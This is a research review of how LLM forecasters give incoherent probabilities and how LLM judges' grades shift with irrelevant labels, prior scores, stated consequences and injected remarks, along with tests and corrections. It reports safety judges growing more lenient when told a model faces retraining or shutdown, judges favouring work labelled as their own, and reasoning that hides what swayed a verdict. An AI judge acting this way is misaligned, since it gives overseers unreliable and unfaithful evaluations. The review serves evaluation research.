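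The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging its answers over five runs barely reduced incoherence, because 95 per cent of them were identical in all five. Incoherence rose when the questions covered two stocks at once or several days. With the number of events fixed at eight, it was higher when the set included an event and all its parts than when the parts belonged to different events, so the increase wasn't just due to asking more questions.

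Adding an irrelevant remark from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way," had a larger effect. Six of the seven remarks clearly raised incoherence, including one that mentioned a phone battery at 70 per cent. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from an uninformed guess that the probability was "around 70%" and from a statement of optimism about the stock. Incoherence started at 0.002, so even after a tenfold increase, some answer has to move by only about two percentage points to restore coherence.

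The information view doesn't justify incoherent forecasts. A user's optimism might reflect real knowledge and justify a higher probability that the stock will rise, but the probability that it won't rise should then fall by the same amount. A remark would cause incoherence if it moved every answer in the same direction. For example, if a mention of "70%" moved each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of two complementary events, both initially 0.5, would each rise to 0.52 and sum to 1.04.

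### Asking about all the outcomes together

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared, falling to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, while pairing events that were less closely related increased it. A model can make its numbers add up when it sees all the outcomes, but when it sees only one, it has to work out the rest and may do so differently each time.

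This probably explains why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) found almost no inconsistency. The study tested models on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from events on the prediction market Kalshi. For events where exactly one of several outcomes could happen, it checked whether a model's probabilities summed to 1 within a small tolerance. All 21 model configurations passed on between 99.3 and 99.6 per cent of these events. The study also checked nested outcomes, such as Bitcoin finishing above $220,000 and above $200,000, where the first can't be more likely than the second. Models put between 90.1 per cent (Grok-3 Mini) and 99.9 per cent (GPT-5 with high reasoning effort) of neighbouring outcomes in the right order.

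The prompt in Prophet Arena lists every outcome, shows each outcome's market price, and asks for all the probabilities in one reply. Market prices are already close to coherent, so a model could score well just by copying them. The scores show that models can give probabilities that add up when asked for all of them together, but not that a model's answers would agree if different users asked about the outcomes one at a time.

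Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that models' probabilities for "yes" and "no" don't always sum to 1. On 100 events, they asked five models for both probabilities, then averaged the "yes" estimate with the one implied by the "no" answer. Averaging brought the stated probabilities closer to the observed frequencies for four of the five models, whereas it would have changed nothing if the two answers had always summed to 1. Some of that change could come from variation between runs.

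### Events and their parts

Real forecasts by GPT-5.1 show larger contradictions when an event has more than two alternatives. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public set of questions about markets, politics, sport and other subjects. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question and a series of broader and narrower versions. For 369 of them, it also wrote a set of alternatives that, together with the original, covered every possibility. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately.

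For an event and its opposite, the average squared difference between the sum and 1 was 0.047, equivalent to missing by about 0.22. For sets of three or more alternatives it was 0.224, equivalent to missing by 0.47. The researchers also averaged ten runs of every forecast, which makes it possible to estimate how much of this was noise. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the noise in a squared error and leaves any systematic part untouched:

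| | Squared error, one run | Squared error, average of ten | Implied share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 0.047 | 0.011 | 85% |
| Three or more alternatives | 0.224 | 0.176 | 24% |

Enough repetition would therefore remove most of the contradiction between opposites, but less than half of the contradiction among several alternatives. Support theory and Costello and Watts's model of random error both predict this difference. But the remaining error is so large that, with an error rate of 0.1, Costello and Watts's model would need about six alternatives to produce it. Because the errors are squared, we also can't tell whether the probabilities usually summed to too much, as both theories predict, or to too little.

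Few studies have tested current models for unpacking, the effect of listing an event's parts within the question. The closest is by Li and colleagues, whose items each had three possible labels, X, Y and Z. Both models were subadditive in this comparison, giving "either Y or Z" less than the sum of their answers for Y and Z. The difference was 0.137 for TypeSafe's Jev and 0.041 for Qwen3.8-27B. Support theory also predicts that "either Y or Z" will seem more likely than "not X", but Jev gave "not X" the higher average. However, these items ask a model to classify a text rather than forecast an event.

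*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tests something similar in small models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It merges some of the options and compares the answers before and after. In a model with 4.5 billion parameters, the mismatch averaged 0.28 when the model gave every original option a probability below 0.5, and 0.06 when it gave one option at least 0.9. These models are very different from current forecasters, but the pattern matches Huang's finding that wording matters most when a model is nearly undecided.

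Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, also found that opposites don't add up to 100%, but they tested words instead of events. They asked 19 models what percentage each word stands for. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to 95.7%, compared with 85% for people. This mismatch affects how a model understands a probability stated in words, but the study didn't test how models judge an event described by its parts.

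Nobody has properly repeated the classic unpacking experiments on current forecasters. To do so, researchers could ask separate copies of a model how likely death is from natural causes, from "cancer, heart attack or some other natural cause", and from each of those three causes separately, repeating each question enough times to average out the noise.

### Coherence and accuracy

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be quite wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. In Prophet Arena, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score, 99.6 per cent, for making the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to 1. It also had the worst Brier score of any model, 0.303, and would have done better by always answering 0.5.

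If a model's probabilities are incoherent, at least one of them must be wrong. The true probabilities are coherent, so the model's largest error is at least the distance from its answers to the nearest coherent set, which a researcher can calculate before the market opens. For Mistral Small 3.2, the largest error among its 14 probabilities for each stock-day was at least 20 percentage points on average.

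The contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5 per cent. The second event implies the first, so its probability can't be higher. The smallest correction sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, this improves both forecasts. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

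Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts GPT-4o-mini with several linked questions and corrects the answers against one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

Yuan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group of linked questions together, using GPT-5.1's reasoning for each question as well as its probabilities. The training reward gave roughly equal weight to accuracy on questions with known outcomes, consistency within the group, and closeness to the original forecasts. The test questions appeared only after both models were released. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

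| Method | Brier score | Sums that should equal 1 | Order of nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction that makes the forecasts coherent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile its forecasts without their reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
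| Trained model without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model shown ten forecasts of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

No other method in the table improved both accuracy and consistency this much. But the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from coherence. The model was just as accurate without the reward for consistency, and nearly as accurate when it never saw the linked questions. The two methods that achieved perfect coherence improved accuracy only slightly or reduced it. Averaging ten forecasts produced about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy, and the remaining difference could be chance.

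Access to the reasoning made much more difference. Without it, the trained model still removed most of the contradictions, but its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. Someone who finds two conflicting forecasts will probably learn more by comparing the reasons for each than by averaging the forecasts.

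## Do labels and background attached to the same work change its grade?

A judge's prompt often includes information besides the work to be graded, such as the author's name, the mark an earlier judge awarded, or the purpose of the verdict. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, irrelevant remarks made forecasts less coherent. Other researchers have tested judges similarly, keeping the graded text fixed and changing only the information about it in the prompt.

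Such background should change a grade only if it is evidence about the work, and Bayes' rule provides a test. For a program that is either correct or incorrect,

odds of correct after the label = odds before × P(label if correct) / P(label if incorrect)

If the label is just as common on incorrect programs as on correct ones, the fraction is 1 and the label should change nothing.

### What the verdict is for

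Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told judges what would happen to the model they were grading. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-32B) ruled 1,520 fixed responses safe or unsafe under four sets of standing instructions. One set was neutral. Each of the other three added one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be shut down, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The researchers expected the threats to make judges more lenient and wide release to make them stricter.

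The largest shift they highlight contradicts that prediction. DeepSeek-R1-32B judged subtly harmful responses to prompts from the safety benchmark HarmBench. It called 33.1 per cent of them unsafe under the neutral instructions, but only 23.3 per cent when told that high-scoring models would be released widely.

Most shifts were much smaller. Across judges, conditions and types of response, the share ruled unsafe fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard, a second safety benchmark. The paper's summary gives a fall of nearly 3 points for the two together, but its detailed results don't support that figure. Judges became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench. On WildGuard, they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13.

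The researchers don't report repeating the experiment's neutral condition. All three comparisons use the same neutral verdicts, so if the judges happened to be strict on that run, they would look lenient in every other condition. The neutral instructions also had no notice of similar length. On HarmBench, the three notices lowered the share of unsafe verdicts by 3.2, 2.0 and 2.8 points, although the notices described very different consequences. The judges may therefore have been reacting to the presence of a notice more than to its content.

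The consequences of a verdict are not evidence about the response, because a harmful answer is equally harmful whether or not the model that wrote it faces retraining. They could still matter to a judge that is unsure, since how much doubt should lead to an "unsafe" verdict depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. This might justify some leniency when a low score leads to a shutdown, but not when a high score leads to wide release, because wrongly passing a harmful model then does more damage.

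Gupta and colleagues also searched the reasoning behind 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts for any mention of the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would likely appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of zero suggests that the search may have failed.

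### Who wrote the code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) added a one-line comment to programs attributing them to either an expert or a beginner. They used 200 correct and 200 incorrect solutions to contest problems in each of five programming languages, and removed the original comments. The judge models reasoned step by step at temperature 0, and the researchers averaged three runs for the commercial models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of programs accepted as correct, averaged across C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

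| Judge | Expert note: correct code | Expert note: incorrect code | Beginner note: correct code | Beginner note: incorrect code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +2.3 | −5.5 | −6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.0 | +0.2 | −3.4 | −3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.5 | −0.7 | −12.1 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.0 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The expert note had little effect, though it made two of the four judges slightly stricter. The beginner note lowered acceptance for all four. The study had no neutral comment, but the expert note partly serves as one because it also adds a single line at the top of the program. Its small effect suggests that adding a comment doesn't by itself explain the larger drops.

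When Python programs had no note, GPT-4o accepted 84.7 per cent of the correct ones and 36.9 per cent of the incorrect ones. The table shows how far knowing that an expert wrote a program could move a reasonable grader. It assumes that unknown authors write correct programs half the time and that experts are known to do so 80 per cent of the time. It gives the probability that a program is correct after GPT-4o's verdict, and after a more reliable check that is right 99 per cent of the time.

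| Author | GPT-4o accepts | GPT-4o rejects | Reliable check accepts | Reliable check rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 70% | 20% | 99% | 1% |
| Expert | 90% | 49% | 99.7% | 4% |

When GPT-4o rejects a program, learning that an expert wrote it should raise the probability that it is correct by about 30 percentage points. The program is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the verdict should stand. Experts would have to be right just over 80 per cent of the time to justify reversing a typical rejection, although a grader could reasonably reverse some of its closest decisions even if experts were right less often. With the reliable check, the label changes the probability by at most 3 points.

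The same arithmetic may explain why GPT-4o reacted more to the beginner note. GPT-4o accepts many incorrect programs, so its acceptances are weaker evidence than its rejections and easier to overturn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, rejects many correct programs, so a reasonable grader in its place would respond more to the expert note. Yet it barely responded to that note and responded strongly to the beginner note.

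The notes carried no information in the experiment, because the researchers attached them to correct and incorrect programs alike. The judges had no way to detect this, but they could have checked the code more thoroughly. When Moon and colleagues had Gemini write test cases and use them to judge Python programs, the beginner note changed acceptance by less than a point. But the expert note still raised acceptance of correct programs by 3.6 points, and overall accuracy fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent, so these tests were far from reliable.

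An expert label can matter more when a judge compares explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" shifted GPT-4o's choice between two answers by 18 percentage points. Expertise is better evidence of the quality of an explanation than of code a judge can test, but when two answers are similar, even a small preference can cause a large shift in choices.

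### An earlier score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a model's score for a text changes when the prompt includes a score attributed to an earlier judge. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The prompt gave no background, said the text was a revision, or said it was a revision and added an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was presented as genuine but was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Each model scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which largely averages out run-to-run noise.

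| Judge | Change in score, earlier score against no background (95% interval) | Change in share passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
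| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | +4.2 |

The average effect was much smaller for code reviews (−0.05) than for summaries, factual answers and creative writing (−0.28 to −0.34). The design can't fully isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the attempt number appeared with it and no condition showed an irrelevant number instead.

Unlike the consequences of a verdict, a genuine earlier score is evidence, since it amounts to a second opinion. A reasonable grader might combine the two:

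new score = (1 − w) × own score + w × earlier score

GPT-4.1 scored one summary almost exactly as the formula predicts. Each additional point in the earlier score raised its new score by 0.27, which suggests a weight w of about a quarter. Its own score was 4.25 and the earlier scores averaged 2.48, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.47, and the actual fall was 0.43. On a piece of creative writing, by contrast, GPT-4.1's score dropped from 5.00 to 4.36, and the size of the earlier score hardly affected the first digit of the new one. A judge that used the earlier score as evidence would lower its own score more after seeing a 1 than after seeing a 3.9.

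The researchers also used 441 business messages that people had sorted into three classes. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent of these errors with no background and 23.0 per cent when told it was doing a revision, but only 11.3 per cent when it saw the wrong label. Its accuracy on the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent when the researchers showed it a wrong label.

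These results show that GPT-4.1 doesn't judge independently, but they don't show that its deference was unreasonable. Over all 441 messages, it was right 49 per cent of the time on its own, and the older model 50 per cent. A judge has good reason to give weight to the verdicts of another judge that is equally accurate. Deferring could only lower GPT-4.1's accuracy here because every label it saw was wrong, whereas in ordinary use about half would have been right.

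Even when one judge reasonably defers to another, this causes a problem if someone later combines their scores. A developer who averages two judges' marks assumes that each adds new information. If the second judge has already moved towards the first, the first judge's errors count twice in the average.

### Authors and nationalities

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed the stated author of 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions, which included no stated author, "a person", and a person from China, France or the United States. The ratings with no stated author serve as a neutral comparison. Each model rated each statement only once per condition, so the study did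 not measure how much ratings vary when the same prompt is repeated.

All four models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a person from China than when no author was stated. Deepseek Reasoner had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points on those topics could be due to chance. On the war in Gaza, however, Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person.

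Deepseek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person" and at 0 when the author was described as a person from China, explaining that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal public healthcare fell from 95 per cent to 0 when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale think these drops occur because the models expect people to share their government's position, and then judge the statement from that position.

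An author's nationality may be evidence about what the author believes, but it is very weak evidence about whether a policy is sound. If anything, someone who contradicts their own government is less likely to be repeating its line. But the models rated agreement rather than the quality of the writing, so the same labels might affect an essay's grade less.

In peer review, a label can change a model's recommendation without changing its assessment of quality. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that revealing who wrote identical manuscripts cut a model's recommendations to reject by about 25 per cent. The model was more likely to recommend rejecting manuscripts from less prestigious institutions, even though it gave them nearly the same quality scores. Because it had already assessed the manuscripts' quality, it had less reason to use an institution's reputation as a guide to quality.

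### "Your own" work

A label can also attribute the work to the judge itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from a common list, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7, three times each, first without labels and then with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". Identical sets scored an average of 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the other label.

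The scores without labels help show whether the label was evidence of how the judge would grade the work. If a judge gives its own work higher marks even without labels, then the label "your own" predicts a higher mark.

| Judge | Own work against others' work, no labels | "Own" against "another model", same work |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | +0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.30 |
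| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.64 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.32 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.65 |

For the first three judges, the "own" label moved scores in the same direction as their preferences when they didn't know whose work it was. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B rated their own work clearly lower when they didn't know it was theirs, yet the "own" label raised their scores, so the increase can't be a sensible use of evidence about their own tastes. The effect was smaller on research proposals, at 0.20 points on a 10-point scale, and the "own" label slightly lowered the scores for feasibility.

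### The newest judges

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon grade the writing in four texts from 0 to 10. Popov had written the texts and never put them online. Only the filename changed, from a plain "Document" to one that named a person or a chatbot. Each model graded each text 152 times under each filename, so even small effects are easy to separate from noise.

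On average, the effects were small. Labels naming a chatbot changed marks by 0.1 to 0.2 points compared with human or neutral labels, raising Claude's marks and lowering those of the other two models. Texts under the name Chen scored at most 0.05 points lower than under the name Sergey. Effects on single texts were larger. Gemini marked an exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen than under Sergey, and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Changing the filename moved Claude's mark on one text by up to 0.85 points, nearly half the gap between its average marks for the best and worst of the four texts.

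A name in a filename gives the judge almost no information about prose it can already read, and the same name can hardly be a good sign for one text and a bad sign for another. Popov repeated the test on 90 texts written by language models and estimated that about 63 per cent of the labels' effect stayed the same from text to text for GPT and Gemini, but only 18 per cent for Claude.

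## Which tests detect the effect, and which corrections reduce it?

Rewording the instruction can't reveal that a filename changes a grade. Swapping filenames can, but it can't reveal that a judge answers yes too often. The table shows which of five faults each of seven test designs can detect. "Mixed in" means that the fault affects the result, but the test can't separate it from other faults.

| Test | Random error | Acquiescence | Valence effect | Sensitivity to synonyms | Sway by labels |
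|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels or known outcomes | Mixed in | Mixed in | Yes, if errors on good and bad outcomes have separate counts | No | No |
| Repetition | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Paraphrase pairs with a repeat baseline | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Negated pairs | Mixed in | Yes | No | Mixed in | No |
| Complementary events | Only in the scatter of the sums | Yes | No | No | No |
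| Panels of linked events | Mixed in | Mixed in | Mixed in | Mixed in | No |
| Fixed content, varied labels | No | No | Only if the label changes who benefits | No | Yes |

The valence effect is the hardest to detect because it cancels out when a researcher adds the probabilities of success and failure. It can change the sum for a panel with more good outcomes than bad, but acquiescence would push that sum in the same direction.

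Two hypothetical judges show how much the choice of test matters. Both rule on 1,000 chatbot responses, half of them harmful. The noisy judge has a 90 per cent chance of being right each time, whatever the wording. The yes-prone judge gives the same answer every time it is asked the same question. It says yes whenever the correct answer is yes, but also in 20 per cent of the cases where the correct answer is no. When asked for probabilities, the noisy judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the yes-prone judge adds 0.1 to the probability of whichever outcome the question names.

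| Test | Noisy judge | Yes-prone judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 90% | 90% |
| Repetition | 82% of verdicts match | 100% match |
| Paraphrase pairs with a repeat baseline | No loss (82% against 82%) | No loss (100% against 100%) |
| Negated pairs | 18% contradictions, acquiescence 0 | 20% contradictions, acquiescence +10 points |
| Two complementary events | Sums scatter around 1.00 | Every sum is 1.20 |
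| Four outcomes, exactly one of which happens | Sum misses 1 by 0.16 on average, or by 0.05 after averaging ten runs | Sum misses 1 by 0.40, however many runs |
| Fixed content, varied labels | No average change | No change |

Human labels don't distinguish the two judges, and both pass the paraphrase test. They also contradict themselves on negated pairs at nearly the same rate. The difference appears only when we compare how often each judge answers yes to both versions in a pair with how often it answers no to both. This comparison shows that only one judge favors one answer over the other.

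A test of labels needs to vary the label's phrasing and position as well as its content. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted remarks into the prompts of judges that inspect the record of an AI agent's work. A remark asserting a fault influenced the judges far more than one asking them to check for it. On four of five datasets, claims that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than matching claims of success. The effect was roughly half as large when the remark appeared in the middle of the record instead of in the standing instructions or at the end. A test that used only favourable remarks in the middle of the record could therefore greatly underestimate how much remarks can influence a judge.

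### Building a fair test

The two wordings have to ask for the same judgment, and people should check that they do. The rebuilt *JudgeSense* has 880 items but only forty pairs of instructions, so a person could check every pair. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded a check in which language models unanimously agreed that the pairs were equivalent, because the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs instead of judging the pairs themselves. Wordings with the same meaning can still differ in layout. The query starts almost halfway through one relevance instruction and a tenth of the way through another.

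When a judge chooses between two answers, the experimenter should show each pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50 per cent. The experimenter should also assign wordings so that they don't reveal the correct answer. In a draft of the rebuilt benchmark, the wordings rotated in step with the true and false statements, so a judge could identify the correct answer from the wording alone. Bellibatlu and colleagues now recommend testing rules that involve no judgment, such as always choosing the longer candidate, before scoring any model. In the final version of the benchmark, that rule is right 48 per cent of the time on relevance and 51 per cent on preference.

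Tests should count refusals separately from unreadable replies. One version of Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which concerned COVID-19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Counting refusals as verdicts would give a judge that refused everything a perfect agreement rate, while counting them as disagreements would record two conflicting judgments where the judge had made at most one. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refused items out of the agreement rate, report how often only one of the two wordings drew a refusal, and add a worst-case figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement. They count unreadable replies as disagreements throughout, because the judge did finish an answer.

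Researchers should group related observations into clusters when they calculate the margin of error. The four prompts about a single item aren't independent, and neither are judges from the same vendor. In *JudgeSense*, ignoring which judges shared a vendor made the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Judges from different vendors also share mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

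### How many items a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real effect. The smallest effect that a test can reliably detect is

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Since the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the loss from item to item, detecting a loss of d takes

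n = (2.80 × s / d)²

Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt but changes its verdict on 5 per cent of items after a rewording. Each item contributes a loss of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is s = √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218. The test needs (2.80 × 0.218 / 0.05)² = 149 items, or about 600 calls at four prompts per item.

Real judges often need more. The published intervals for *JudgeSense*, which come from 250 items, imply the following.

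| Judge and task | Repeat baseline | 95% interval for the loss | Smallest detectable loss with 250 items | Items needed to detect a loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factuality | 1.000 | 0.024 to 0.076 | 0.037 | 140 |
| Qwen3 14B, factuality | 0.930 | 0.010 to 0.076 | 0.047 | 220 |
| Qwen3 8B, factuality | 0.912 | 0.020 to 0.098 | 0.056 | 310 |
| GLM 5.2, coherence | 0.670 | −0.012 to 0.118 | 0.093 | 860 |

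Even 860 items might not be enough for GLM 5.2, because noise also shrinks the loss that the test measures. Reducing the noise first, for instance by comparing majority verdicts, would help more than adding items.

These numbers are for distinguishing a 5-point loss from zero. Showing that the loss exceeds a threshold of 2 points requires (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many items, because the margin is only 3 points. The perfectly repeatable judge would need about 415 items. In *JudgeSense*, 36 of the 87 results that passed the repeat-baseline rule were smaller than the smallest effect they could have detected, so those results are inconclusive and are not evidence of stability.

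### Does the written reasoning reveal the influence?

Reading a judge's explanations can miss the effect, though it takes much less work than running hundreds of paired prompts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* proposes that a judge should either ignore an irrelevant label or acknowledge in its explanation that the label changed its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), the judges preferred answers labelled as new (2025) to answers labelled as old (1950), and answers labelled as human to answers labelled as a language model's. None of their written explanations gave the label as a reason.

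Models trained to reason at length may be more open about what influences their answers. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for other models. But such hints are easy to recognise and name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* also compared how often two models with different training mentioned less obvious influences, such as an applicant's gender, and found very little difference.

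Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, compared the reasoning of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a forecasting model built on Qwen3 8B, with its internal state. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. For each of 1,303 removals, they measured how far the forecast, averaged over three runs, moved, and whether the text of the reasoning changed more than it did between runs of the same prompt. The two measures were weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.215. The forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23 per cent) the reasoning changed no more than usual between runs.

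The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether a forecast would prove correct. They ran it on the removals and on a second test, in which they added a fake article to the prompt for each of 489 questions, including the original 354. The change in the probe's reading correlated with the change in the forecast at 0.565 and was in the right direction in 84 per cent of cases. That share was 78.5 per cent in the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed.

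The gap between 0.565 and 0.215 probably overstates the probe's advantage, because the higher figure includes the fake articles and the lower one covers only the removals. The measure of reasoning is also crude, since it compares words and strings of characters rather than arguments. Averages of three runs still vary by chance, so in some of the 107 cases the removed article may have had no influence for the reasoning to reveal. The reasoning looks better in the tests with fake articles, where the model adopted and openly cited the fake article on 81 per cent of questions and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5 per cent.

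The study also tested changes in evidence rather than wording. A forecast should change when a relevant article is removed, so these shifts aren't framing effects, and nobody has shown that the same probe tracks a shift caused by a paraphrase. Using the probe would require running both versions of the prompt and having access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial judges lack. Someone who has run both versions can compare the answers without the probe.

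### Repeating the question

Averaging repeated answers is the simplest correction. A judge's score under a given wording can be written as

score = quality + b + e

where b is a shift that the wording causes every time and e is a random error that differs between runs. Averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of e by √n, but every run contains the same b, so the average does too. In Yagubyan's experiments with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, single scores on a 10-point scale had a standard deviation of about 0.6 around their mean, which gives a margin of error of 1.2 points. Averaging 16 runs would cut the margin to 0.3. A wording that adds half a point would still add half a point.

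Majority voting likewise reduces random error but not consistent bias. With three runs per response, the majority verdict of the invented noisy judge is right 97 per cent of the time instead of 90, while the yes-prone judge stays at 90 per cent however many runs are used. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a judge gets an item wrong 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 runs will be wrong 75 per cent of the time.

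Yagubyan estimated how many runs a majority vote needs to match the verdict from all 50 runs. Pairs count as hard if at least 10 per cent of the runs, on average, went against the majority.

| Pairs of answers | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy pairs | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard pairs | 15 | More than 50 |

A single run matched the 50-run verdict 86.6 per cent of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 cut the share of verdicts that went against the majority, at no extra cost, from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so ordinary comparisons should need fewer runs. On a close pair, even the 50-run verdict is little better than chance, and the judges' scores for the two answers typically differed by less than 0.4 points. Reporting a tie would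 often be more informative than paying for more runs.

A match with the 50-run verdict doesn't show that the verdict would hold under other wordings. A second instruction changed a quarter of the majority verdicts Yagubyan compared. But that instruction also told the judge to work step by step, so some of those changes may reflect a different method of judging, not just different wording.

How much repetition is worthwhile depends on how the scores will be used. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its GPT-4o-mini judgments ten times on samples of 200 items. The 95 per cent intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. This is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

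### Rewording and reversing the question

Averaging over several wordings can reduce b itself, provided that the wordings push the score in different directions. Let τ be the standard deviation of the shift across wordings and σ the standard deviation between runs. With W wordings and r runs of each, the average has a standard deviation of

√(τ²/W + σ²/(W × r))

If σ is 0.6, as in Yagubyan's scores, and τ is 0.3, the average of twelve runs of one wording has a standard deviation of 0.35. This falls to 0.23 with four wordings run three times each, and to 0.19 with twelve wordings run once each. All three designs use twelve calls, so using a new wording for every call reduces the variation most. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* describes a version of this method that combines the verdicts of three judges given slightly different prompts with the same meaning. Since this repeats the judgment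 and rewords the prompt at the same time, a steadier result doesn't show which of the two helped.

If every wording asks whether something is harmful, the answers may all be biased towards yes (acquiescence). Asking the opposite question as well can remove this bias. For forecasts, averaging P(success) and 1 − P(failure) removes acquiescence but leaves any valence effect. Putting both questions in one prompt usually makes the two probabilities sum to 1, but it can't show whether they would if the questions were asked separately.

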